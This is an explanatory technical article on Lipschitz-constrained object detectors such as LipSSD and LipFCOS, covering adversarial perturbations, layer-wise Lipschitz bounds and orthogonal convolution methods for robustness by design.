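# Lipschitz-constrained object detectors: bounding a detector's sensitivity to input perturbations through its layers

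## Object detectors, worst-case perturbations and the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz-constrained object detector is a neural network that locates and labels objects in an image, and whose layers cannot amplify a change in their input by more than a factor its designers fix in advance. Ordinary detectors have no such limit. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked six detectors from three widely used families with barely visible changes to the image. The detectors missed objects, reported objects that were not there, or attached the wrong labels. This weakness matters in practice because people use or want to use detectors in settings such as cars, trains and landing aircraft.

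The Lipschitz constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician who studied functions that change no faster than a fixed rate. Applied to a network, this idea means that if no layer enlarges any disturbance, a stack of such layers cannot enlarge one either. Most of the theory concerns image classifiers, which return one label per image. A detector returns much more, and part of its output passes through steps that the theory does not cover directly.

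### What a detector returns

The Single Shot MultiBox Detector, introduced by Liu, Anguelov and colleagues in *SSD* (2015), is a convenient example. SSD covers the image with a fixed set of "default boxes" of several sizes and shapes. A 300 × 300 pixel input has 8,732 of them. For each box, the network computes a score for every object class, a score for "background", and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit an object. Pascal VOC, a standard benchmark, has 20 classes, so the network outputs 25 numbers per box and 218,300 per image, nearly all of them for boxes that cover background.

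A softmax function converts the scores for each box into confidences between 0 and 1. The steps after this use no learned weights. The first is *confidence thresholding*, in which the program drops every candidate whose confidence is below a cut-off. SSD's cut-off is only 0.01, but it still removes most of the boxes.

Several boxes usually remain for the same object, and removing the duplicates requires a measure of overlap. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If one of two identical boxes is shifted sideways by half its width, they share half the area of one box and together cover one and a half times that area, so their IoU is 1/3.

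*Non-maximum suppression* then works through the candidates, class by class:

1. Keep the box with the highest confidence.
2. Delete every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold.
3. Go back to step 1 with the boxes that remain, until none is left.

Liu and colleagues choose a threshold of 0.45 and keep at most 200 detections per image, while *Efficient Single-Shot Multibox Detector for Construction Site Monitoring* (2018) describes the same procedure with a threshold of 0.5.

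Researchers grade the resulting list with *mean average precision* (mAP). In the version called mAP@50, a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box of the same class is at least 50%. Suppose the test images contain four buses, and the detector reports four, of which the first, second and fourth in order of confidence are correct. After each report, researchers compute *precision* (the share of reports so far that are correct) and *recall* (the share of real buses found so far). Precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.5, and it is 0.75 when the detector finds the third real bus, at a recall of 0.75. It never finds the fourth. Average precision is the mean precision over equally spaced recall levels. With eleven levels from 0 to 1, and the best precision available at or beyond each level, the average precision for buses is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0) / 11, or about 0.68. The mAP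 is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

mAP@50 depends on the order of the confidences, not their absolute size, except where a threshold applies. It also allows considerable error in position, since a box can slide sideways by a third of its width before its IoU with its old position falls to 0.5. An attack that only nudges boxes may therefore leave mAP@50 unchanged.

### Perturbations with a budget

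To a network, an image is a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 of them. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length that an attacker adds to the first, and its size in the ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The attack budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. A perturbation δ must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and it must also keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. An *adversarial* perturbation is one that an attacker has chosen within these limits to do as much damage as possible. In practice, attackers run an optimisation that finds a very damaging perturbation, which isn't guaranteed to be the worst.

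An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε = 3, spread evenly over a 300 × 300 image, changes each value by about 0.006, or one and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A perturbation of the same size could instead turn three black pixels white. Spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 image, it changes each value by less than half a step, so the same ε is a different test at a different resolution. An ℓ∞ bound instead limits the largest change to any one value, and an ℓ0 bound limits how many pixels may change.

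A network's behaviour under ordinary noise, such as real cameras produce, is weak evidence of its behaviour under attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, compared the two on images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but about half still received the right label. Perturbations of about 0.06, optimised against the particular network, caused it to mislabel every digit.

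Against a detector, an attacker can pursue several ends. *TOG* (2020), which describes a family of such attacks, distinguishes three:

- **Vanishing.** The detector loses objects that it had found, in the extreme case all of them.
- **Fabrication.** The list fills up with objects that do not exist.
- **Mislabelling.** The boxes stay where they were and the classes change. In an example that Chow and colleagues give, a stop sign becomes an umbrella while the detector still finds the other objects in the picture.

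All of them use the detector's gradients, the same quantities that guide its training, to find which small changes in the pixels alter the output most. *TOG* also includes a "universal" perturbation, which an attacker computes once and can then add to any image to make objects vanish. Attackers can target other properties too, such as the time the detector needs per image.

A classifier fails when a perturbation changes which class scores highest. A detector has to decide, for many objects at once, whether there is an object, where it is and what it is, and Chow and colleagues point out that poor localisation can also spoil the classification. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Lipschitz-constrained version of SSD, adds that the steps after the network are another difficulty. In those steps, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Suppose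 two overlapping boxes on one car have confidences of 0.81 and 0.80. A shift of 0.02 between them reverses which one non-maximum suppression keeps, and if the discarded box was the better placed, the final box jumps although nothing inside the network changed much. Similarly, if the IoU between the boxes drops from 0.46 to 0.44, the detector can report two cars instead of one.

SSD's large number of candidate boxes probably makes it easier for an attacker to fabricate an object and harder to make one vanish. An attacker can fabricate an object by pushing just one of the 8,732 default boxes over the threshold. Erasing an object means pushing down every box that covers it, and SSD's training gives high scores to several neighbouring boxes at once. This reasoning is based only on the design and doesn't establish how large either effect is.

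### The Lipschitz constant

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f, written Lip(f), is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. In words, the output never moves more than L times as far as the input does.

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope on its graph. The function f(x) = 3x + 1 has constant 3, so if x changes by 0.1, the output changes by 0.3. The absolute value |x| and the ReLU, max(0, x), both have constant 1, despite their kinks at zero. The ReLU is the most common of the *activation functions* used between a network's layers. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without bound, but on the interval from 0 to 1 its constant is 2.

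In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, except networks that use attention (the central operation of transformers). After ordinary training, however, the value of this constant is unknown. Computing it exactly for a deep network is intractable, so one bounds it layer by layer instead.

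Most of a network's learned weights are in linear layers, including convolutions, which compute Wx + b. If the input changes by δ, the bias b cancels and the output changes by Wδ. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the length of Wδ to the length of δ. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and sends (1, −1) to itself. These two directions are perpendicular, so any input change can be split into a component of length p along the first and a component of length q along the second. The output change then has length √(9p² + q²), which is at most 3√(p² + q²), or three times the length of the input change. A change along (1, 1) reaches this limit, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 3.

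The two stretch factors, 3 and 1, are the *singular values* of W, and the largest singular value is its *spectral norm*. The same argument with more directions shows that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of any linear layer equals its spectral norm. The spectral norm can be larger than every individual weight and the length of every row. In the example, the largest entry is 2 and each row has a length of about 2.24, but the spectral norm is 3. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Parseval Networks* that limiting the length of the rows does not control the spectral norm unless the rows are also orthogonal to one another.

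Dividing W by 3 makes the layer *1-Lipschitz*, meaning its output never moves further than its input. But a change along (1, −1) then shrinks to a third of its length. Much of the work on constrained layers aims to avoid this shrinkage.

### From one layer to twenty

For two functions that follow one another, the constants multiply:

Lip(f∘g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g).

The function g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most Lip(g), and f multiplies the resulting distance by at most Lip(f), so together they multiply it by at most Lip(f) · Lip(g). Repeating this step for every layer gives a *global bound*, an upper limit on the whole network's Lipschitz constant that holds for every possible input.

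The product of the layers' constants is very sensitive to depth. With a constant of 1.5 per layer, twenty layers give a bound of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. For a perturbation of size ε = 3, that bound allows the network's scores to move by almost 10,000, which is too loose to be useful. With a constant of 1 per layer, the bound is 1, and the same perturbation can move the scores by at most 3. Even a constant of 1.1 per layer gives a bound of 6.7 after twenty layers. Designers could go below 1, but at 0.9 per layer the bound drops to 0.12, and the network can then barely respond to real differences between images.

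The bounds are worse for a real network than in the example. Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds for the eight learned layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 793,000. They noted that a sufficiently small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist, because it is only an upper limit.

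The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be larger than the network's true constant. For example, |x| can be written as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), a small network whose layers have the constants √2, 1 and √2. Their product is 2, but the true constant of |x| is 1. The final sum is most sensitive when both of its inputs rise together, which never happens here because one of them is always zero. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) uses the same function to show this gap for the ℓ∞ norm, where the layer-wise bound is also 2. Such gaps compound in deep networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that the global bound grows exponentially with depth and that the network may be far less sensitive around a given input than the bound suggests. One response is to compute *local* constants, which hold only near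 a particular image. Lipschitz-constrained detectors instead constrain every layer during training so that the product stays small.

### What "robust by design" means

Lébé and colleagues call their detector "robust by design" because its layers themselves limit its sensitivity to perturbations. This limit applies to every perturbation of a given ℓ2 length, including those from attacks not yet invented, and the detector does not need adversarial images in training. The main alternative, *adversarial training*, uses attacked images to train the network, and its benefit may depend on the attack and perturbation budget used.

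A prediction's robustness depends on how far the winning score leads its rivals, relative to the network's Lipschitz constant. Dividing a fragile network's final scores by 1,000 lowers its Lipschitz constant by a factor of 1,000, but each box keeps the same top class, and the same perturbations still change it. A small constant is therefore not enough, and training must also produce a large enough lead.

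The usual way to test whether a detector is hard to fool is to attack it and measure how far its mAP falls. This gives an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower the mAP further. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands the known attacks until someone tunes an attack better.

A *certificate* removes that doubt by giving a radius, computed for a particular input, within which no perturbation can change a stated output. If a classifier's Lipschitz constant is known, finding the radius takes a single run of the network, because it can be calculated from the constant and the gap between the top two scores. Brau and colleagues explain that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. A heavily trained network may resist every attack but offer no way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier has exact certificates whose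 radii can be too small to be useful. A certificate guarantees only that the output is stable, so an incorrect prediction can also be certified.

LipSSD belongs in the "robust by design" category but has no certificate. Its constraint covers the class scores but not the final layers that adjust the boxes, and a proof about the final detections would also have to account for thresholding and non-maximum suppression. All the evidence for its robustness therefore comes from testing it against attacks.

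### A short history

This line of work began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues computed their layer-wise bounds and suggested, but did not try, penalising large ones during training. Cisse and colleagues tried something similar in 2017. After each training step, they adjusted the weight matrices of their Parseval networks towards orthogonality, which held the constants near 1. The resulting classifiers kept their accuracy on small images and resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. To stabilise the training of image generators, Takeru Miyato and colleagues published spectral normalisation in 2018, a method that divides a layer's weights by an estimate of their spectral norm. A year later Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse observed that layers with only this limit tend to shrink the gradients needed for learning. They proposed GroupSort, an activation function that sorts values within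 small groups and so preserves their overall length. The approach reached detectors in 2020, when Jonathan Becktor and colleagues combined spectral normalisation with GroupSort in a detector for use at sea. They tested this two-class detector on noise and blur, so its resistance to deliberate attack is unknown. In July 2026 Lébé and colleagues, who know of no other constrained detector before their own, published LipSSD. They replaced spectral normalisation with layers whose singular values all stay close to 1, and tested the detector against attackers with full access to the network, using Pascal VOC and images of road traffic and airport runways.

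## Choosing a detector and deciding which parts to constrain

To keep a detector's global bound small, a designer needs an architecture built from operations with known, modest Lipschitz constants. In most detectors, a *backbone*, usually taken from an image classifier, turns the image into *feature maps*, which are grids that hold a list of numbers for each region of the image. Smaller networks called *heads* turn those lists into class scores and box coordinates. Both parts rely mainly on convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Because convolutions are linear, a designer can limit their spectral norms. The difficulties come from how architectures connect the convolutions and from the other operations they use.

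### Convolutional detectors

SSD is a *one-stage* detector, which predicts classes and boxes directly from the feature maps. Its backbone is a chain in which each layer feeds the next, so the bound is the product of the layers' constants. Lébé and colleagues chose SSD because they found the alternatives harder to control and other researchers often use it to test adversarial robustness.

RetinaNet and FCOS are also one-stage and convolutional, but they combine their maps in a *feature pyramid*. The pyramid takes a coarse map from deep in the backbone, doubles its height and width, and adds it to a finer map from an earlier layer. If the enlargement copies each value into four positions, it doubles the length of any change, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. Suppose three backbone maps each have a constant of 1 relative to the image. The coarsest pyramid level then has a bound of 1, the next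 has 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the finest has 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The designer can undo this growth by adding fixed scaling factors.

RetinaNet usually has a ResNet backbone, which raises a similar problem. Each ResNet block computes x + f(x), and the Lipschitz constant of this sum can be as large as 1 + Lip(f). ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, so even if every f is 1-Lipschitz, they contribute a factor of up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. *LipsFormer* (2023), which proposes a Lipschitz version of the transformer, divides each f by the number of blocks. Doing the same in ResNet-50 would reduce the factor to at most (1 + 1/16)¹⁶, or about 2.6. Becktor and colleagues chose RetinaNet for *Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea* (2020), and their constrained version outperformed the standard one under moderate noise.

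Recent versions of YOLO, another one-stage family, contain CSP and C2f modules, which split a feature map, send part of it through further convolutions, and join the pieces again. Lébé and colleagues consider these modules harder to control. If a change in the input reaches the join along k paths, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the joined output can change by up to √k times as much as the input. Because this factor is finite, YOLO can still be constrained, though less conveniently.

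Faster R-CNN is a more serious problem because it has two stages. The first stage proposes regions that may contain objects, and the second cuts out the features in each region ("ROI pooling") and classifies them. Keeping or discarding a region is an all-or-nothing decision in the middle of the network. The original ROI pooling also rounds region edges to the feature grid, so moving an edge from 7.49 to 7.51 changes which features are included. A function with jumps like these has no Lipschitz constant. SSD has jumps too, but only in the thresholding and non-maximum suppression that follow the network, so its raw scores can still have a Lipschitz bound. When SSD appeared, Liu and colleagues also reported slightly higher accuracy for it on Pascal VOC, with 74.3 mAP compared with 73.2 for Faster R-CNN.

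CenterNet, which represents each object as a peak in a map of object centres, might suit a bound better. According to the survey *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), this representation reduces the need for heavy post-processing. Neither Becktor and colleagues nor Lébé and colleagues tried CenterNet.

### Why attention has no global bound

DETR, a detector based on transformers, does without non-maximum suppression altogether, which would remove one obstacle to a certificate. But it relies on attention, and standard attention isn't Lipschitz. If the rows of a matrix x hold the features at n positions, one attention unit computes

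Att(x) = softmax(x W_Q (x W_K)ᵀ / √d) x W_V,

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned weights and d is the length of the lists being compared. The first product gives a score for every pair of positions. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output at that position is a weighted average of the features at all positions. In a convolution the weights are fixed, but here they depend on the input, so a change in the input also changes what the layer multiplies it by.

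Suppose three positions hold one number each, t, 10 and −10, and all learned weights are 1. When t is 0, the first position weights all three equally, so its output is their mean, 0. When t is 0.01, its output is about 0.67, so it has changed 67 times as much as the input. If the other two numbers are 100 and −100, the factor for a very small t is nearly 6,700. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved the general result by showing that when one position's features are zero, its output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of the others' features, and this variance has no upper limit.

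Pixel values are limited, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. However, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the number of positions and the size of the input. Kim and colleagues note that the true constant may be too large to be useful, and that the range of inputs to later attention layers depends on the weights of earlier ones.

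Kim and colleagues' substitute scores each pair of positions by the negative squared distance between their features instead of a dot product. It is Lipschitz if W_Q and W_K are the same matrix, but its ℓ2 bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of positions. For a layer with eight parallel attention units of width 32, whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of 1, their formula gives a bound of about 146 for a 19 × 19 feature map and about 378 for a 38 × 38 map. Dividing the output by the bound brings the bound down to 1 but also weakens the signal.

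They tested how the constraints affect performance by training networks to predict the next character in text. With eight layers, the test loss (lower is better) was 1.017 for standard attention, 1.024 for the distance-based version, and 1.079 when they also divided by the smaller bound, which is for the ℓ∞ norm. With more layers, the distance-based version reached 1.008 at best, and the version with the division reached 1.029. Both were also easier to train than standard attention, which failed beyond ten layers at a fixed learning rate. The effect on a detector's accuracy is unknown, and a feature map can have far more positions than a short text.

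*LipsFormer* instead compares only the directions of the features, which is Lipschitz even when W_Q and W_K differ, as long as a small constant prevents division by zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilising training. Lébé and colleagues therefore had good reason to leave out DETR.

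### SSD as rebuilt in LipSSD

SSD's backbone is VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. Liu and colleagues removed the last layer and turned the other two fully connected ones, fc6 and fc7, into convolutions. They then added a series of extra convolutions that produce smaller and smaller maps. The heads read six maps, from fine to coarse:

| Feature map | Grid | Boxes per position | Default boxes |
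|---|---|---|---|
| conv4_3 | 38 × 38 | 4 | 5,776 |
| fc7 | 19 × 19 | 6 | 2,166 |
| conv8_2 | 10 × 10 | 6 | 600 |
| conv9_2 | 5 × 5 | 6 | 150 |
| conv10_2 | 3 × 3 | 4 | 36 |
| conv11_2 | 1 × 1 | 4 | 4 |

Keeping just one feature map to simplify the problem would lose too much accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used only fc7, with about the same total number of boxes, mAP fell from 74.3 to 62.4.

LipSSD keeps this layout. Lébé and colleagues replace the convolutions in the backbone and extra layers with orthogonal ones, ReLU with GroupSort, and most of the pooling with ℓ2-norm pooling. They keep one max-pooling layer because its windows overlap and ℓ2-norm pooling doesn't suit it. They constrain the classification head but not the box-regression head, and leave confidence thresholding and non-maximum suppression unchanged. They describe both heads as shared by all six maps, whereas the original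 SSD has separate filters for each map.

### LipFCOS

Lébé and colleagues also built LipFCOS to test whether the approach works beyond SSD. FCOS has no default boxes. At each position in a feature map, it predicts class scores, the distances to the four sides of the object's box, and a "centerness" score, which estimates how close the position is to the object's centre. Standard FCOS has five pyramid levels, with positions spaced 8 image pixels apart at the finest level and 128 at the coarsest. Every level goes through the same two "towers" of four convolutions each, one for classes and one for boxes.

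LipFCOS constrains the backbone, the pyramid, both towers and the final class predictor, but not the final convolutions for boxes and centerness. The backbone is VGG, which avoids the residual additions of a ResNet. Lébé and colleagues do not explain how they bound the upsampling and addition steps in the pyramid, so its actual Lipschitz constant is unclear. For airport runways, which are small in the images, they removed the two coarsest pyramid levels to stabilise training. LipFCOS resisted attacks better than FCOS on both the road and runway images, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on SSD's design.

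Leaving the centerness layer unconstrained matters because standard FCOS ranks its detections by combining centerness with the class score. An attacker who changes the centerness can reorder the detections even if the class scores barely change. Lébé and colleagues attach centerness to the box tower, while *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) describes it as a branch beside the class scores. In either position, an unconstrained final layer sets no advance limit on the combined score's sensitivity to input changes.

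### Leaving the box head free

Lébé and colleagues leave the box head unconstrained because it is an open question how well Lipschitz networks can perform regression, the prediction of continuous quantities. Regression may be harder for these networks than classification because it depends on the exact output values. Halving all of a classifier's scores leaves the same class ranked first, whereas halving a box head's outputs puts the box in the wrong place.

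In principle, though, a 1-Lipschitz network should be able to place boxes. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019) that norm-constrained networks with GroupSort can approximate any Lipschitz function, although training may not find a good approximation. The required sensitivity also looks modest. Suppose an object 50 pixels tall becomes one pixel wider, and it differs from the background by only 0.01 in each colour channel. The image then changes by √150 × 0.01, or about 0.12. For a default box 60 pixels wide, the correct SSD outputs change by only about 0.02, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 is more than enough here, even with such a faint edge.

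No one has published a direct test of how constraining the box head affects accuracy. Lébé and colleagues do not report results for a LipSSD with a constrained box head, so it is unknown how much accuracy they preserved by leaving it unconstrained. In an informal project, *1-Lipschitz Layers Beyond Classification*, Tran (2024) found that a small SSD with spectral normalisation throughout detected nothing, but that version also constrained the class outputs and the first layer.

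Leaving the box head unconstrained removes any limit, set before training, on how far a perturbation can move a box. Lébé and colleagues also train LipSSD without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so nothing keeps the unconstrained layer from becoming very sensitive. Even if the class scores are stable, moving the boxes can change which ones non-maximum suppression keeps.

The loss is smaller than it appears, because SSD's box head is only the final convolutions, and their input features come from the constrained backbone. This may help explain why LipSSD withstood even attacks on the box positions better than SSD did. A Lipschitz constant of 1 would also have guaranteed little at the perturbation budgets used on Pascal VOC. SSD multiplies a default box's width by the exponential of one of the head's outputs. With a constant of 1, a perturbation of size 3 could change that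 output by 3 and make the box 20 times as wide, while a perturbation of size 0.1 could widen it by only about 11%. Many implementations rescale the outputs, which changes these figures, but constraining the head would still be most useful against small perturbations.

### Pretrained weights and the SSD baseline

Detectors usually start from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Orthogonal layers can't use these weights directly because they convert free parameters into an orthogonal matrix each time the network runs, which can destroy the features learned in pretraining. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) mixes its two inputs, but the nearest orthogonal matrix is the identity, which leaves them unchanged. Replacing ReLU and max-pooling changes the features further, so later layers receive inputs they weren't trained on.

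Spectral normalisation alone would do less damage, because it only divides each layer's weights by a single number. In a ReLU network with suitably adjusted biases, this rescales the final scores, which preserves the ranking of the classes but makes the network no more robust.

LipSSD therefore could not start from ordinary ImageNet weights. Lébé and colleagues do not say whether the standard SSD they compare it with started from them. If it did, the difference in performance reflects both the constraint and the pretraining.

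Pretraining can improve accuracy substantially. *ScratchDet* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) trained a VGG16-based SSD from random weights on the same Pascal VOC training images and reached 67.6 mAP, compared with 77.2 for Liu and colleagues' pretrained version. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises features during training, raised the score to 78.7 without pretraining. Lébé and colleagues' SSD also scores 78.7, but they removed batch normalisation. Their score is 11 points higher than that of the *ScratchDet* model without batch normalisation, so they probably used pretraining, although their different optimiser may account for part of the difference. Pretraining doesn't help every detector. *DSOD* (2017) reports 70.3 mAP with it and 70.7 without it for a small network of a different design.

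This uncertainty affects how much the constraint appears to reduce accuracy. On Pascal VOC images without perturbations, LipSSD scores 56.6 and SLipSSD, its less tightly constrained variant, scores 65.1. These scores are 22.1 and 13.6 points below the SSD baseline, but only 11 and 2.5 points below Zhu and colleagues' detector, which was trained from random weights. Comparing results from different papers is rough, but as much as half of LipSSD's apparent loss could come from the missing pretraining. Training the standard SSD from random weights under the same conditions would settle the question. Lébé and colleagues suggest pretraining a 1-Lipschitz backbone on ImageNet as a longer-term remedy.

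### The normalisation of conv4_3

The original SSD contains another operation that can make a bound useless. Features in conv4_3 have a different scale from those in the other maps, so Liu and colleagues rescale the feature vector v at each position to a length of 20, computing 20v/‖v‖, and then let training adjust the 20. This operation isn't Lipschitz near zero. The vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are about 0.014 apart, but rescaling turns them into (20, 0) and (0, 20), which are about 28 apart, an increase by a factor of 2,000. Shorter vectors give even larger factors. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator makes the Lipschitz constant finite but still very large.

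Lébé and colleagues do not mention this step, so it is unclear whether LipSSD retains it. If it does, the class scores for 5,776 of the 8,732 default boxes have no useful bound, even though every convolution that leads to them is 1-Lipschitz. Anyone rebuilding LipSSD should check this first. The step could be removed, as in Zhu and colleagues' detectors, which worked without it. It could also be replaced by shortening vectors longer than 20 to length 20 and leaving the rest unchanged, which is 1-Lipschitz.

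### Components of the two detectors

| Component | LipSSD | LipFCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone convolutions | Constrained | Constrained |
| Activations | Changed from ReLU to GroupSort | Constrained; exact type not stated |
| Pooling | Changed to ℓ2-norm pooling, except one overlapping max-pooling layer | Not stated |
| Normalisation of conv4_3 | Not stated | Not part of FCOS |
| Extra layers or feature pyramid | Constrained | Constrained; bound on enlargement and addition not stated |
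| Classification | Head constrained | Tower and final predictor constrained |
| Box regression | Head left free | Tower constrained; final convolution left free |
| Centerness | Not part of SSD | Final convolution left free |
| Thresholding and non-maximum suppression | Left unchanged | No change reported |

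## Replacing the convolutions

The simplest way to constrain a convolution is *spectral normalisation*, which divides the layer's weights by an estimate of their spectral norm. LipSSD instead uses *orthogonal* convolutions, which are meant to keep every singular value at 1, not just the largest. They take more computation to train, and the method LipSSD uses for most of its layers falls well short of this.

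### Spectral normalisation

Finding all the singular values of every layer at every training step would be slow, as Miyato and colleagues note in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They need only the largest one, and *power iteration* estimates it by multiplying a vector by the matrix again and again. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction that the matrix amplifies most, so the vector gradually turns towards that direction. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) gives the steps for a matrix W:

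1. Start with a random vector u.
2. Compute Wu and divide it by its length to get v.
3. Compute Wᵀv and divide it by its length to get a new u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as needed, then take vᵀWu as the estimate.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a spectral norm of 3. Starting from u = (1, 0), one round of power iteration gives an estimate of 2.86, and a second gives 2.998. Training changes the weights only slightly at each step, so a single round per step is enough if u is kept from the previous step. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so the normalised layer's Lipschitz constant can be slightly above 1, and any guarantee has to account for this.

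A looser version divides the weights only when their spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* reports that this version trained faster in supervised learning experiments.

Either way, one number rescales the whole layer, so bringing the largest singular value to 1 usually leaves the others below 1. The resulting shrinkage compounds with depth. A signal scaled by 0.9 in each of twenty layers keeps about 12% of its size (0.9²⁰), and one scaled by 0.5 keeps about a millionth.

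Gradients shrink too, because training passes them backwards through Wᵀ, which has the same singular values as W. The early layers therefore receive a weak training signal. The finished network is also less sensitive than its bound allows. If its true constant is 0.12, the gaps between its class scores can be at most 12% as large as a constant of 1 would permit, but a certificate based on the bound still divides them by 1.

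### Keeping every singular value at 1

Anil, Lucas and Grosse's remedy in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* is *gradient norm preservation*, meaning that each layer passes gradients back without shrinking them. A square weight matrix does this if it is orthogonal, with all its singular values equal to 1. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some input directions, but it still preserves the length of gradients if its weight matrix has orthonormal rows. With more outputs than inputs, orthonormal columns preserve the length of the input instead, and part of a gradient can be lost on the way back.

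Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that requiring orthogonality does not limit the functions a network can represent if the network has a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and a gradient of length 1 at almost every input. One can replace every weight matrix in such a network with one whose singular values are all 1, without changing the function. They also trained small networks to reproduce a cone, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. Orthogonal layers fitted the cone better than spectral normalisation and needed fewer training steps, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions.

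To make a matrix orthogonal, they use an algorithm that Åke Björck and C. Bowie published in 1971. It repeats the update

M ← 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM.

Each iteration leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, then 0.975. Smaller values take longer to approach 1. A value of 0.1 reaches only 0.33 after three iterations and 0.97 after seven, and a value of exactly 0 stays at 0.

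Large singular values diverge under Björck iteration. For example, 3 becomes −9 and then 351. Lébé and colleagues therefore first divide the matrix by its spectral norm, which they estimate with power iteration. A small error in that estimate does no harm here, because 1.5s − 0.5s³ stays between −1 and 1 for every s from 0 to 2. A single iteration brings a singular value of 1.05 back below 1.

About 15 iterations usually give a close approximation, but for wide layers this takes too much computation to do at every training step. Anil, Lucas and Grosse use two or three during training and 15 or more at the end. The layers are therefore only roughly orthogonal during training, but this did not hurt performance in their classification tasks.

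### Why a convolution is harder than a matrix

A convolution is linear, so it can be written as one matrix that acts on the whole feature map. Along one dimension, each row of this matrix holds the same weights as the row above, shifted by one position, a pattern called *Toeplitz*. With two image dimensions and many channels, the matrix is *doubly block-Toeplitz*, meaning that Toeplitz blocks are themselves arranged in the same shifted pattern. For SSD's conv4_3, which has 512 input and output channels and a 38 × 38 map, the matrix has 739,328 rows and as many columns. Each of its 547 billion entries is either zero or a copy of one of 2.4 million weights.

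Apart from size, another obstacle is that Björck iteration enlarges the kernel. If M represents a 3 × 3 convolution, MMᵀM is a convolution with a 7 × 7 kernel, and the next iteration makes it 19 × 19. The kernel would soon be as large as the feature map, and cropping it back to 3 × 3 would generally destroy the orthogonality.

### Reshaped kernel orthogonalisation

*Reshaped kernel orthogonalisation* (RKO) avoids the huge matrix by working on the kernel's weights directly. It reshapes a k × k kernel into a matrix M with one row per output channel and k² columns per input channel, so conv4_3 gives a 512 × 4,608 matrix. Lébé and colleagues normalise and orthogonalise this matrix for every standard convolution in LipSSD.

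M is now 1-Lipschitz, but the convolution may not be, because it applies M to overlapping windows. At each position, the output is no longer than the window that M multiplies. With a 3 × 3 kernel and a stride of 1, each pixel enters up to nine windows, so adding up the squared lengths gives

‖output‖² ≤ sum of all ‖window‖² ≤ 9‖input‖².

The convolution's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 3, and multiplying the kernel by 1/3 reduces the constant to at most 1. With a stride of 2, a pixel enters at most four 3 × 3 windows, so the factor is 1/2. If the stride equals the kernel size, the windows don't overlap and no correction is needed. Lébé and colleagues mention such a factor for LipSSD but don't give its value.

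The correction is necessary in general. For example, a single-channel kernel with nine weights of 1/3 has Euclidean norm 1 when reshaped into a row, but it triples the brightness of a uniform image away from the borders. Spectral normalisation needs the same correction if the implementation estimates the norm of the reshaped kernel instead of the norm of the convolution.

For other kernels, the factor is far smaller than necessary. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with a centre weight of 1 and eight weights of 0 only copies its centre pixel. Its row has length 1, so Björck iteration doesn't change it, and the convolution already preserves every image exactly. RKO still multiplies the kernel by 1/3. Ten such layers reduce the signal to about 1/59,000 of its size, which the bound allows because it only limits amplification.

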